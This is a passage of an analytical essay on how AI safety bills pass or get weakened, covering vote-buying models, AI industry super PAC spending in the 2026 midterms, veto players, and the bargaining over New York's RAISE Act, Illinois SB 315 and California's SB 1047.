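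Buzard and Saiegh's model also changes the rule about equal protection. A side brings the legislators it rewards to the same level of support if they are all equally unpredictable, much as Groseclose and Snyder's sponsors do, but it may not if some are more unpredictable than others. In the paper's numerical examples, moderately unpredictable legislators receive the most, and very unpredictable ones receive less because an offer does little to make their votes dependable.

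Buzard and Saiegh report that voting records from the House of Representatives support these predictions. Their finding is better evidence of which members lobbyists court than of how large a coalition they try to build.

Sponsors must also know how much opponents can spend. In the nine-member legislature where some members dislike the bill, rewarding seven members at a total cost of 64.7 protects the bill against opponents with a budget of 20. If opponents have 21, they can win over three of the seven and defeat the bill. Preparing for a budget of 30 raises the cost of the same coalition to 88, which is 23.3 more than sponsors need to spend if opponents have only 20. A campaign that considers defeat much worse than overspending should therefore prepare for a larger opposing budget than it expects.

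How much protection the sponsors need also depends on what opponents know. Everyone can read an amendment, but a promise to campaign for a lawmaker may stay private. If opponents don't know which members have such promises, they may spend money on the wrong members, and the sponsors can get by with less protection. Secrecy could also backfire if opponents underestimate the sponsors' strength and launch a campaign that public promises would have deterred.

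### Concessions that cannot shrink

A larger coalition saves money in the model only because each member can receive less. Some real rewards can be divided this way. A campaign with twenty volunteers can split them among five lawmakers or seven, and a national organisation can shift its election spending between districts. Sponsors facing AI industry super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, are in much the same position as sponsors facing the model's opponents.

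Changes to a bill's text are different because they apply to everyone. Suppose five lawmakers support an AI safety bill after its author weakens a different section for each of them. Two more offer to join if the author weakens two other sections. Opponents would then have to win over three supporters instead of one to defeat the bill, but the law would be less valuable because seven sections would be weakened instead of five.

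The two extra votes would reduce the overall damage only if they let the author restore some of the original five sections. That is possible while the author is still negotiating, but much harder after the author has publicly promised the changes, since restoring a section would break that promise and might drive away the lawmaker who asked for the change. A campaign that expects strong opposition should therefore look for spare votes before it agrees to weaken the text.

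Amendments also break the model's assumption that each vote has its own price. The model overstates the cost if one amendment wins four votes at once, and understates it if meeting one member's demand drives away two existing supporters.

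## AI industry election spending and the protection of wide margins

AI companies and their investors can legally pay for election advertising, but not for lawmakers' votes. In the 2026 midterm campaign, they funded ads through super PACs on both sides of the argument over regulation.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. One arm, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, spends on Republicans. By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates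 had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The tracker at Citation Needed shows only $75.8 million for its three super PACs, but the network also has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may have less effect because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates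 they see as friendly to the AI industry.

Meta concentrated on state elections. A committee it backs spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) put Meta's total at $1.9 million by late June. These sums are small compared with the federal networks' spending, but state legislative campaigns are usually much cheaper, and states have passed most AI safety laws so far.

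The industry side raised more money but spent less. Gage's figures, from election filings up to November 6, show that the industry side spent $27.9 million and groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million. Filings can lag behind spending, so the industry figure may be too low. Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by July and then about $10 million on the general election, which suggests a total closer to $35 million, still less than the other side spent.

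### The New York 12th district primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he then ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was leaving, Leading the Future made him its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. By July the network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, so nearly all of its spending against candidates had targeted Bores.

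Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The other side then backed him, with Public First spending about $15 million by Stan's count. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts total spending by all the groups supporting him at $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

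Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. He also had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future did not claim that its advertisements had caused Bores's loss. Asked about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, argued that the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand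 votes of winning.

Calvin's explanation leaves out the $19 million. A little-known candidate who receives that much advertising would probably rise in the polls whether or not anyone had attacked him. The simplest explanation for the loss is that Lasher was the favourite throughout. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls him the presumptive nominee from the start, and Rogelberg also describes him as the expected winner. The result alone does not establish whether the attack reduced or increased Bores's vote.

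Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda, so the seat's likely vote on a federal AI bill barely changed. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million without gaining a vote against regulation, but it had shown other lawmakers that sponsoring an AI law could draw similar spending against them.

### Counting wins

By July, 25 of the 28 primary candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, according to CNBC. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. But Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. If each of the 26 candidates whose races were over had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would have won anyway.

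Crypto companies had already used this strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Some of the more prominent general-election races involving AI money appear below. The sums come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the results also draw on Gage.

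| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group: about $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
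| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

These losses are no better evidence than the primary wins. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so most groups that backed Republicans in close races were going to do badly. Public First's record suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans that it backed. All the Democrats won, but Ricketts was the only Republican who did.

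Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. Gage counts 11 defeats for the 11 candidates they targeted, but this includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people who lost were Republicans. A swing to the Democrats could explain every defeat except that of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California.

The elections showed that lawmakers can support AI regulation and still win. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the State Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

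### Election spending as a bid for votes

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, opponents wait until a bill's sponsors have made their offers and then try to win over the cheapest supporters. Election spending resembles this in one way, because a super PAC can keep its money until it sees who supports a bill. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million. It has said it is preparing for 2028, and lawmakers who vote for an AI bill in 2027 will know that it has money left to spend.

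But the threat is much less precise than an offer in the model. A lawmaker who votes in 2027 has to guess whether an attack will come in 2028 and whether it will work, and one who votes against the bill cannot be sure of a reward. The New York primary also shows that an attack can bring in money for its target, whereas the sponsors in the model cannot respond to an attack.

Much of the spending also comes before there is a bill to vote on. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, 42% of it for or against Bores. In a safe seat, the primary can be the only election a lawmaker has much chance of losing, so the threat of primary spending can put pressure on members who have no reason to fear the other party. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance,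 told The Texas Tribune that AI spending would "certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress. No one can yet confirm this from the 2026 results, because the new members have not taken their seats.

The biggest difference is how the opponents' cost rises as a coalition grows. In the model, opponents must pay every member they win over, so a campaign can protect a bill by adding supporters. In elections, spending against one lawmaker can frighten many others at no extra cost.

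### Wide margins and exposed sponsors

Suppose turning one House member against a bill costs $8.1 million, the amount Leading the Future spent against Bores. If the bill has only the 218 votes it needs, opponents can defeat it by turning one member. If it has 235, they must turn 18, which would cost about $146 million. That is more than Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April, so 17 spare votes would be enough to protect the bill.

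A wide margin also gives opponents less reason to punish any one supporter. They can tell voters that any member who supported a bill was responsible for it if it passed by one vote, but a bill that passed by 35 would have passed without that member.

Both arguments are weaker if opponents can change many votes by making an example of one member. If they spend $8.1 million against one member and 17 others change their votes because they fear being next, that spending has turned 18 votes. Kovacevich described the spending partly as a signal to other politicians that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

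Sponsors are the most exposed to this kind of threat, and a large floor vote does little to protect them. The $20 million that Leading the Future has left would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. If the network chose two targets at random from a bill's 235 supporters, each would have less than a 1% chance of being attacked, compared with a one-in-three chance if it chose from the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Introducing a bill is therefore much riskier than voting for it, and a bill needs a sponsor before it can get a vote.

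Some evidence suggests that lawmakers have become more cautious. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI, and that candidates have avoided the subject. But Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act only weeks after Bores lost. The spending therefore did not deter everyone, though the bill's introduction is little evidence of whether other lawmakers quietly gave up on bills they were considering.

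Safety groups can deter sponsors too. When Trahan and Obernolte published their Great American AI Act in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements attacking Trahan because the draft would displace state laws. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks such attacks may discourage lawmakers who want AI safety rules but would accept trade-offs that the main safety groups reject. A campaign that expects to need new sponsors should consider that risk before attacking current ones.

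A wide margin also protects a result only until the next vote. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and that the proposal then returned.

### The easiest clause to remove

Opponents who cannot defeat a bill may still be able to remove the part they dislike most. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay from before the midterms, Leicht argues that this is the main danger for safety groups that join broad alliances on AI.

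Leicht imagines a large bill that combines popular measures, such as protections for children, with rules for frontier developers. Leading the Future might be unable to stop the bill because voters care too much about children's safety, but it could press lawmakers to drop the frontier rules, which few voters would miss. Leicht doubts that the safety groups' partners would risk their own sections of the bill to save those rules, especially if dropping them brought the industry on board. He adds that, over time, child-safety groups and unions might stop inviting safety groups to meetings because those groups attract wealthy opponents.

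Spare votes can make this problem worse. Suppose 60 House members will support a bill only if it requires independent audits of frontier developers, while its other supporters care only about its protections for children.

| | Support it with or without audits | Support it only with audits | Total | Without audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower coalition | 200 | 60 | 260 | 200, fails |
| Broader coalition | 230 | 60 | 290 | 230, passes |

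In the narrower coalition, the bill can't pass without the 60 members, so its leaders have to keep the audits. Adding 30 supporters who care only about children makes the bill more likely to pass, but it also lets the leaders drop the audits and still win. A safety group that helped recruit those 30 would have weakened its own position.

The audits are also unprotected in the narrower coalition if the 60 members would reluctantly vote for a bill without audits. A safety group therefore needs to know how many lawmakers would vote against the final bill if its section were removed, and whether the bill could pass without their votes. The group could also try to make its section harder to separate from the popular ones, for example by having the same auditors check a company's protections for children and its tests for catastrophic risks.

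Leicht's critics can point to strong public concern about AI. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake succeeded because few voters were paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans are starting to care intensely about AI. An industry attack may therefore give a candidate an issue to campaign on. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, although the year also favoured Democrats.

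Most of the evidence from November is about data centers, however. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers played a large or decisive role in their choice of candidate for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. These results weaken the industry's threat against AI regulation in general, but they do not refute Leicht's argument about the less familiar parts of a bill, because a voter who is angry about a data center may not notice if Congress drops an audit requirement.

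Safety groups can also respond by spending money of their own. Leicht predicted that they could not match the industry's money or protect everyone it threatened. He was wrong about the amount, since groups favouring regulation outspent the industry in 2026. A lawmaker who already wants to sponsor an AI safety bill can now expect substantial help if Leading the Future attacks them.

That help may do little to persuade an undecided lawmaker. Bores received more than twice as much outside support from AI groups as Leading the Future spent against him, but he still lost a race that had become a national fight over AI. Leicht observes that some lawmakers would rather keep AI money out of their elections, whichever side wins. Such a lawmaker might still vote for a popular bill along with 289 others, but would have little reason to object when someone proposed removing the audits.

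## Governors, filibusters and other vetoes over AI safety bills

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that laws become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their positions move further apart. For a federal AI bill, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president.

Suppose a scale of AI laws runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest bill anyone has proposed), and existing law is at 0. The House would most like a law at 60, the Senate one at 50 and the president one at 20. If each prefers whichever law is closer to its favourite, the president will sign anything up to 40, because 40 is as far from 20 as existing law is. The House and Senate would accept much stricter laws, but nothing above 40 can become law without a two-thirds vote in both houses. Fifty more votes in the House would not raise that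 limit, but persuading the president to favour a law at 30 would raise it to 60.

The Senate makes no difference in this example, because it would accept any law that the House and the president both accept. Tsebelis (2000) writes in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that the other two "absorb" a veto player whose position lies between theirs. He gives the example of France, where President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing majority. A president from the majority's own side would have signed them, so the same power would have had no effect. Similarly, a governor who wants the same AI law as the legislature is no extra obstacle, while one who wants a much weaker law largely decides how strong the law can be.

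### The 60th senator

A campaign needs to know whose vote decides whether a bill passes. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that in Congress this is the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

In a hypothetical Senate, 100 senators are ranked by how strict an AI law they want, from 99 for the first to 0 for the last, one point apart. The bill's author aims for 50, the middle of the chamber, but needs 60 votes, and the 60th senator wants 40. The president supports the bill, and a senator who is indifferent votes yes.

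| Existing law | Strictest bill up to 50 that can pass | Senators in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 20 | 50 | 65 |
| 35 | 45 | 60 |
| 40 to 50 | None | |

If there are no rules at all, even the 75th senator finds a law at 50 no worse than nothing, so the bill gets 15 spare votes without any concessions from its author. If existing law is at 42, 54 senators would prefer a bill at 50, but it would fail. Krehbiel calls the range in which existing law cannot be changed the gridlock interval. The interval grows if the president opposes the bill, because the author then has to satisfy the 67th senator, who wants only 33.

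Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, adds that Krehbiel meant his theory to explain why winning coalitions in Congress are usually bipartisan and larger than a bare majority. This partly weakens the objection of critics who cited large majorities against Riker. A coalition of 60 senators has nine more votes than a bare majority, but it is minimal under the filibuster rule because the bill fails if any one of them leaves.

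The table also suggests that a first federal AI law should be easier to pass than a later one that strengthens it. State laws complicate this, because if a federal bill would displace the rules in California, New York and Illinois, a senator who likes those rules will not treat existing law as 0.

Both theories are better at identifying who has to agree than at predicting what they will accept. Krehbiel's model puts every policy on one line and leaves out parties, whose leaders can keep a bill from reaching a vote. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) excludes cases in which someone accepts a law they dislike in return for a promise on another issue, because such trades would make almost any outcome possible. AI bills are well suited to such trades, because legislators can exchange preemption for safety rules.

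### Votes needed to pass a bill and to override a veto

| Chamber | To pass | To override |
|---|---|---|
| California Assembly | 41 of 80 | 54 |
| California Senate | 21 of 40 | 27 |
| New York Assembly | 76 of 150 | 100 |
| New York Senate | 32 of 63 | 42 |
| Illinois House | 60 of 118 | 71 |
| Illinois Senate | 30 of 59 | 36 |
| US House | 218 of 435 | 290 |
| US Senate | 60 of 100 to end debate, then 51 | 67 |
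| US Senate, budget reconciliation | 51 of 100 | 67 |

The federal figures, apart from the 60 votes to end debate, assume that everyone votes. The state figures stay the same however many members are absent. New York's constitution, for example, requires the votes of two-thirds of the members elected to each house to override a veto (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*). If a share *a* of members is absent, a rule that requires half of all members requires 0.5/(1 − *a*) of those present. With 20 of California's 80 Assembly members absent, a bill needs 41 of the remaining 60 votes, or 68%, and a veto override needs 54.

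Members who will never vote for a bill have a similar effect. If 20 senators would oppose any AI regulation, sponsors need 60 of the other 80, so just over a quarter of the senators who are open to persuasion can block the bill.

Tsebelis uses the filibuster to explain David Mayhew's finding that about as many important laws passed when the parties shared control of the federal government as when one party held all of it. A party with the House, the White House and a Senate majority still usually needs votes from the other party's senators. In 2025 and 2026 the Republicans had 53 senators, so an ordinary AI bill needed at least seven others to reach 60 votes, which is probably one reason Cruz and Thune were negotiating with Klobuchar.

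Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster because Senate rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill, which can then pass with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice president's. But Congress must first adopt a budget resolution that calls for the bill, and any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is incidental to its purpose. Keeping such a provision after an objection takes 60 votes. Money for federal model testing could probably survive an objection, but an audit requirement or a power to suspend dangerous models probably could not, since its main purpose is to regulate companies.

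### How Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

In June 2025, the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. That was 16 more votes than needed to override a veto in the Senate and 19 more in the Assembly. Yet Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like both of the bill's sponsors, got most of its text rewritten before she signed it that December.

Hochul did this through chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill in return for legislative leaders' promise to pass a second bill changing it. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, she has used this tool more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven bills. No rule obliges the legislature to keep this promise after the governor has signed, but no legislature has tried breaking one. Doing so would gain it one stronger law and probably lose it the governor's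 trust on hundreds of later bills.

Hochul's opening proposal nearly copied California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, the sponsors would not accept it, and for a while neither side compromised. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version kept SB 53's structure but restored some of what the sponsors wanted.

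| | Bill the legislature passed | Hochul's opening offer | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned, but the developer must assess and report the risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report required on reasonable belief that an incident has happened | Yes | No | Yes |
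| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office for AI oversight | No | No | Yes, paid for by developers |

The sponsors also won a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks. Hochul's draft would have required them to describe only their approach. The new office can write further rules, so the law could become stronger without another vote. The threshold for a catastrophe also fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

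However, the rewrite dropped "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. It also tied the main duties to annual revenue of more than $500 million. City & State points out that some developers raise billions from investors while earning very little, and that the original test, based on computing costs, would have reached more companies in countries such as China.

Hochul was not responsible for everything missing from the law. Bores's original bill included independent audits and whistleblower protections, but MultiState notes that earlier amendments removed both. Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section. A safety group that blamed Hochul for the loss of audits would lobby the wrong person next time.

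The final text applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, a change that could help the law survive a legal claim that the state is regulating commerce elsewhere. Courts can block a law that every elected veto player has approved, so accepting the narrower text may have increased the law's expected value.

Whether the deal as a whole was good depends on a campaign's priorities. The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called it an enormous win and stressed where it went further than California. That comparison is fair when judging the deal against Hochul's offer, but compared with the June bill, the sponsors had lost the only section that prohibited a company from releasing a dangerous model.

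### The governor's offer and the sponsors' refusal

Tsebelis argues that a legislature normally has the advantage over an executive because it writes the bill and the executive can only accept or refuse it. Chapter amendments can reverse these roles. On the scale from 0 to 100, suppose the legislature wants a law at 100, the governor wants 40, and there is no existing law. If the legislature makes the last offer, it can propose 80, the strictest law the governor would accept. If the governor makes the last offer, she can propose 40, which the legislature prefers to nothing. The second law is half as strict, although neither side's preferences have changed. If the legislature could reliably override a veto, it would get 100 in either case.

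The final RAISE Act was stricter than Hochul's opening offer, so that offer cannot have been her last. The sponsors' consent mattered because without an agreement she would have had to sign the June bill or kill it. Killing it would have been awkward because President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, eight days before she signed the act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes her signature as an apparent act of defiance. She also seems to have wanted some AI law of her own to announce. The sponsors' willingness to refuse a weak deal probably helped them more than their 19 spare votes in the Assembly.

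### Why 119 votes did not threaten the governor

New York's legislature last overrode a governor's veto in 2006, according to Gotham Gazette's *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*. It overrode none between 1872 and 1976, and most later overrides concerned budgets or taxes.

The closest parallel is the failed override attempt of 2018. Both chambers had unanimously passed a bill to fund full-day kindergarten, and Governor Andrew Cuomo vetoed it. The Republican-run Senate voted unanimously to override him, but Speaker Carl Heastie declined to follow in the Assembly, where Cuomo's fellow Democrats had the majority, so the veto stood. Heastie was still Speaker when the RAISE Act passed. In City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren’t using them* (2024), he called overrides "nuclear options".

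Legislators have reasons to avoid veto overrides. Hank Sheinkopf, a Democratic consultant, told City & State that the governor controls the agencies that members rely on to get things done for their constituents. Another consultant, Jake Dilemani, thought retaliation by Governor Hochul was possible but unlikely. Even if he is right, each member has to weigh a small chance of punishment against a bill that may matter much more to its sponsors.

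A few doubtful members could have defeated an override of the RAISE Act, because an override has to succeed in both chambers. If a fifth of the bill's supporters had refused to oppose the governor, the Senate would still have had enough votes, with 46, but the Assembly would have had 95, five short of the number it needed.

Members can also vote for a bill because they expect the governor to stop it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told CalMatters (2024) that California legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer". Governor Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, including SB 1047. Of these, 170 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, but the legislature has not overridden a governor since 1979. One of the 170 was Scott Wiener's bill on drug costs, which passed 70 to 0 and 38 to 2. Wiener argued that legislators should be willing to override vetoes occasionally,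 but he did not ask them to override this one.

The New York Senate passed the rewritten RAISE Act in January 2026 by 58 to 1, the same tally as for the original, according to AI Law Wiki. Some senators may have preferred the stricter original, and by January they were honouring a deal. Still, a governor seeking a weaker bill doesn't need to worry about opposition from members who will vote for either version.

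Timing also favoured Hochul. By long-standing arrangement, New York's legislature usually waits for the governor to ask for a bill before sending it to her. The RAISE Act passed on June 12 but reached her only in December. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that it would have died by pocket veto if she had not acted by the end of the year. A pocket veto happens when a governor lets the time for signing run out, and City & State (2025) explains that lawmakers cannot override one. They could have passed the bill again in 2026, but she could have vetoed it again, as she did with a judges' bill in 2022.

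The earlier rule for comparing offers gives a rough estimate of whether the sponsors should have refused the deal. Suppose the June bill was worth 100 to them, the compromise 65, and another attempt the next year 30. If Hochul was certain to veto the June bill, refusing made sense only if an override had at least a 50% chance. At 5%, a generous estimate given the state's history, refusing was worth 33.5. But she might have been bluffing. With the same 5% chance of an override, refusing made sense only if the sponsors thought the chance of a bluff was above 47%. Her veto threats were somewhat credible, since she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

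### Illinois and a governor who agreed

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 five days later, according to NBC News reporting cited by anintent (2026). *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker announced on the day of the House vote that he would sign the bill. He signed it on July 6. Both votes were well above the three-fifths required to override a veto in Illinois, but the legislature did not need an override because it had, in Tsebelis's terms, absorbed the governor as a veto player.

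Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York's final law.

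Illinois got audits and New York did not, but the size of the majorities does not explain the difference. SB 315 won a larger share of the lower house than the RAISE Act but a smaller share of the upper house. The two states differed more in the positions of the governor and the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed SB 315 before Pritzker signed it, while trade groups warned about liability and the effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. In New York, Andrews reports that the two companies supported the final version, which Hochul had already brought close to California's law. The earlier backing in Illinois may have made Pritzker's decision easier.

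SB 315 also required less than the June version of the RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. They cannot block a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous, and a company with a weak plan could pass.

The order in which the states acted probably mattered too. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but before the bill reached Hochul, so she had an existing, weaker text to offer. By 2026, developers were already preparing to follow similar laws in California and New York, so Illinois legislators could take those rules as given and argue about one addition. California's compromise seems to have weakened the sponsors' position in New York and then helped the sponsors in Illinois. Two cases cannot establish this,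 and Pritzker may just have wanted a stronger law than Hochul did.

### When a supermajority gives real bargaining power

The situation in Kansas is the opposite of New York's. Republicans have a legislative supermajority, and the governor, Laura Kelly, is a Democrat. They overrode about two-thirds of her vetoes in the 2026 session, MultiState (2026) reports. Republican leaders had no party reason to protect her, and she had good reason to expect them to schedule override votes. In Kentucky, an override needs only a bare majority, so almost any coalition that can pass a bill can also override a veto if it stays together.

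Legislatures sometimes override governors of their own party. Gotham Gazette describes Republican legislatures in Oklahoma and Mississippi overriding Republican governors in 2020. Those disputes were about budgets and teachers' pay, which directly affect many members' districts. Most legislators have less to lose if a veto of an AI safety bill stands, so a supermajority from the governor's party is weaker evidence of an override threat than it would be for school funding.

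Before making concessions to reach two-thirds, a campaign should ask supporters whether they would vote to override their own governor, ask the chamber's leaders whether they would call that vote, and check that the bill will reach the governor while the legislature can still respond. If all three conditions hold, the votes between a majority and two-thirds may be worth a substantial concession, because they can make the governor's consent unnecessary. In New York's Assembly, two-thirds is 100 votes. If the Speaker will not schedule an override, the 100th vote gives the sponsors no added power over the governor, although it may still replace a supporter who defects before passage.

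Sponsors have to keep something they can concede when the governor asks for changes. The RAISE Act lost its audits before the legislature voted and its ban on dangerous releases afterwards. If sponsors give up audits to raise a bill from 90 Assembly votes to 119, they cannot offer that concession to the governor, and may have to give up the release ban instead.

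## What the amendments to California's SB 1047 and SB 53 bought

Scott Wiener weakened both of his AI safety bills in the last weeks before the California Legislature voted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both bills passed with more votes than they needed, so it isn't obvious what Wiener gained by weakening them.

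### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The State Senate passed it in May 2024, and technology companies then campaigned against it as it moved through the Assembly.

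On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support SB 1047 but promised to if the committee made every change on a long list. It wanted developers to choose what went into their own safety plans, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The committee passed the bill on August 15 with amendments from Wiener. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic had requested some version of each of the main amendments.

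| Provision | Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolish it | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Penalty of perjury for false statements about compliance | Remove it | Removed |
| Legal standard | Judge a developer's "reasonable care" partly by its safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", with the plan as one factor |
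| Enforcement before any harm | Limit it to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Remove the rule | Removed |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove the rule | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days instead of 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |

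Anthropic's letter shows what the company wanted, but other companies may have asked for the same things. Calvin credited the changes to feedback from industry, academics and open-source developers, without naming anyone. In *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, Bustamante (2024) attributes the changes to industry advice.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was probably the largest concession. Instead of having to vouch for the model to some extent, a developer would only have to do what a sensible person would do in its position, which is already the usual test in American negligence cases. Other changes took little away from the bill's purpose. The pricing rule, for example, had nothing to do with catastrophes, and dropping it removed a reason for startups and cloud companies to object.

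A few amendments made the bill stronger. Developers would have had to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports instead of only sending them to a regulator. Auditors would have had to follow binding rules and could have been fined for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

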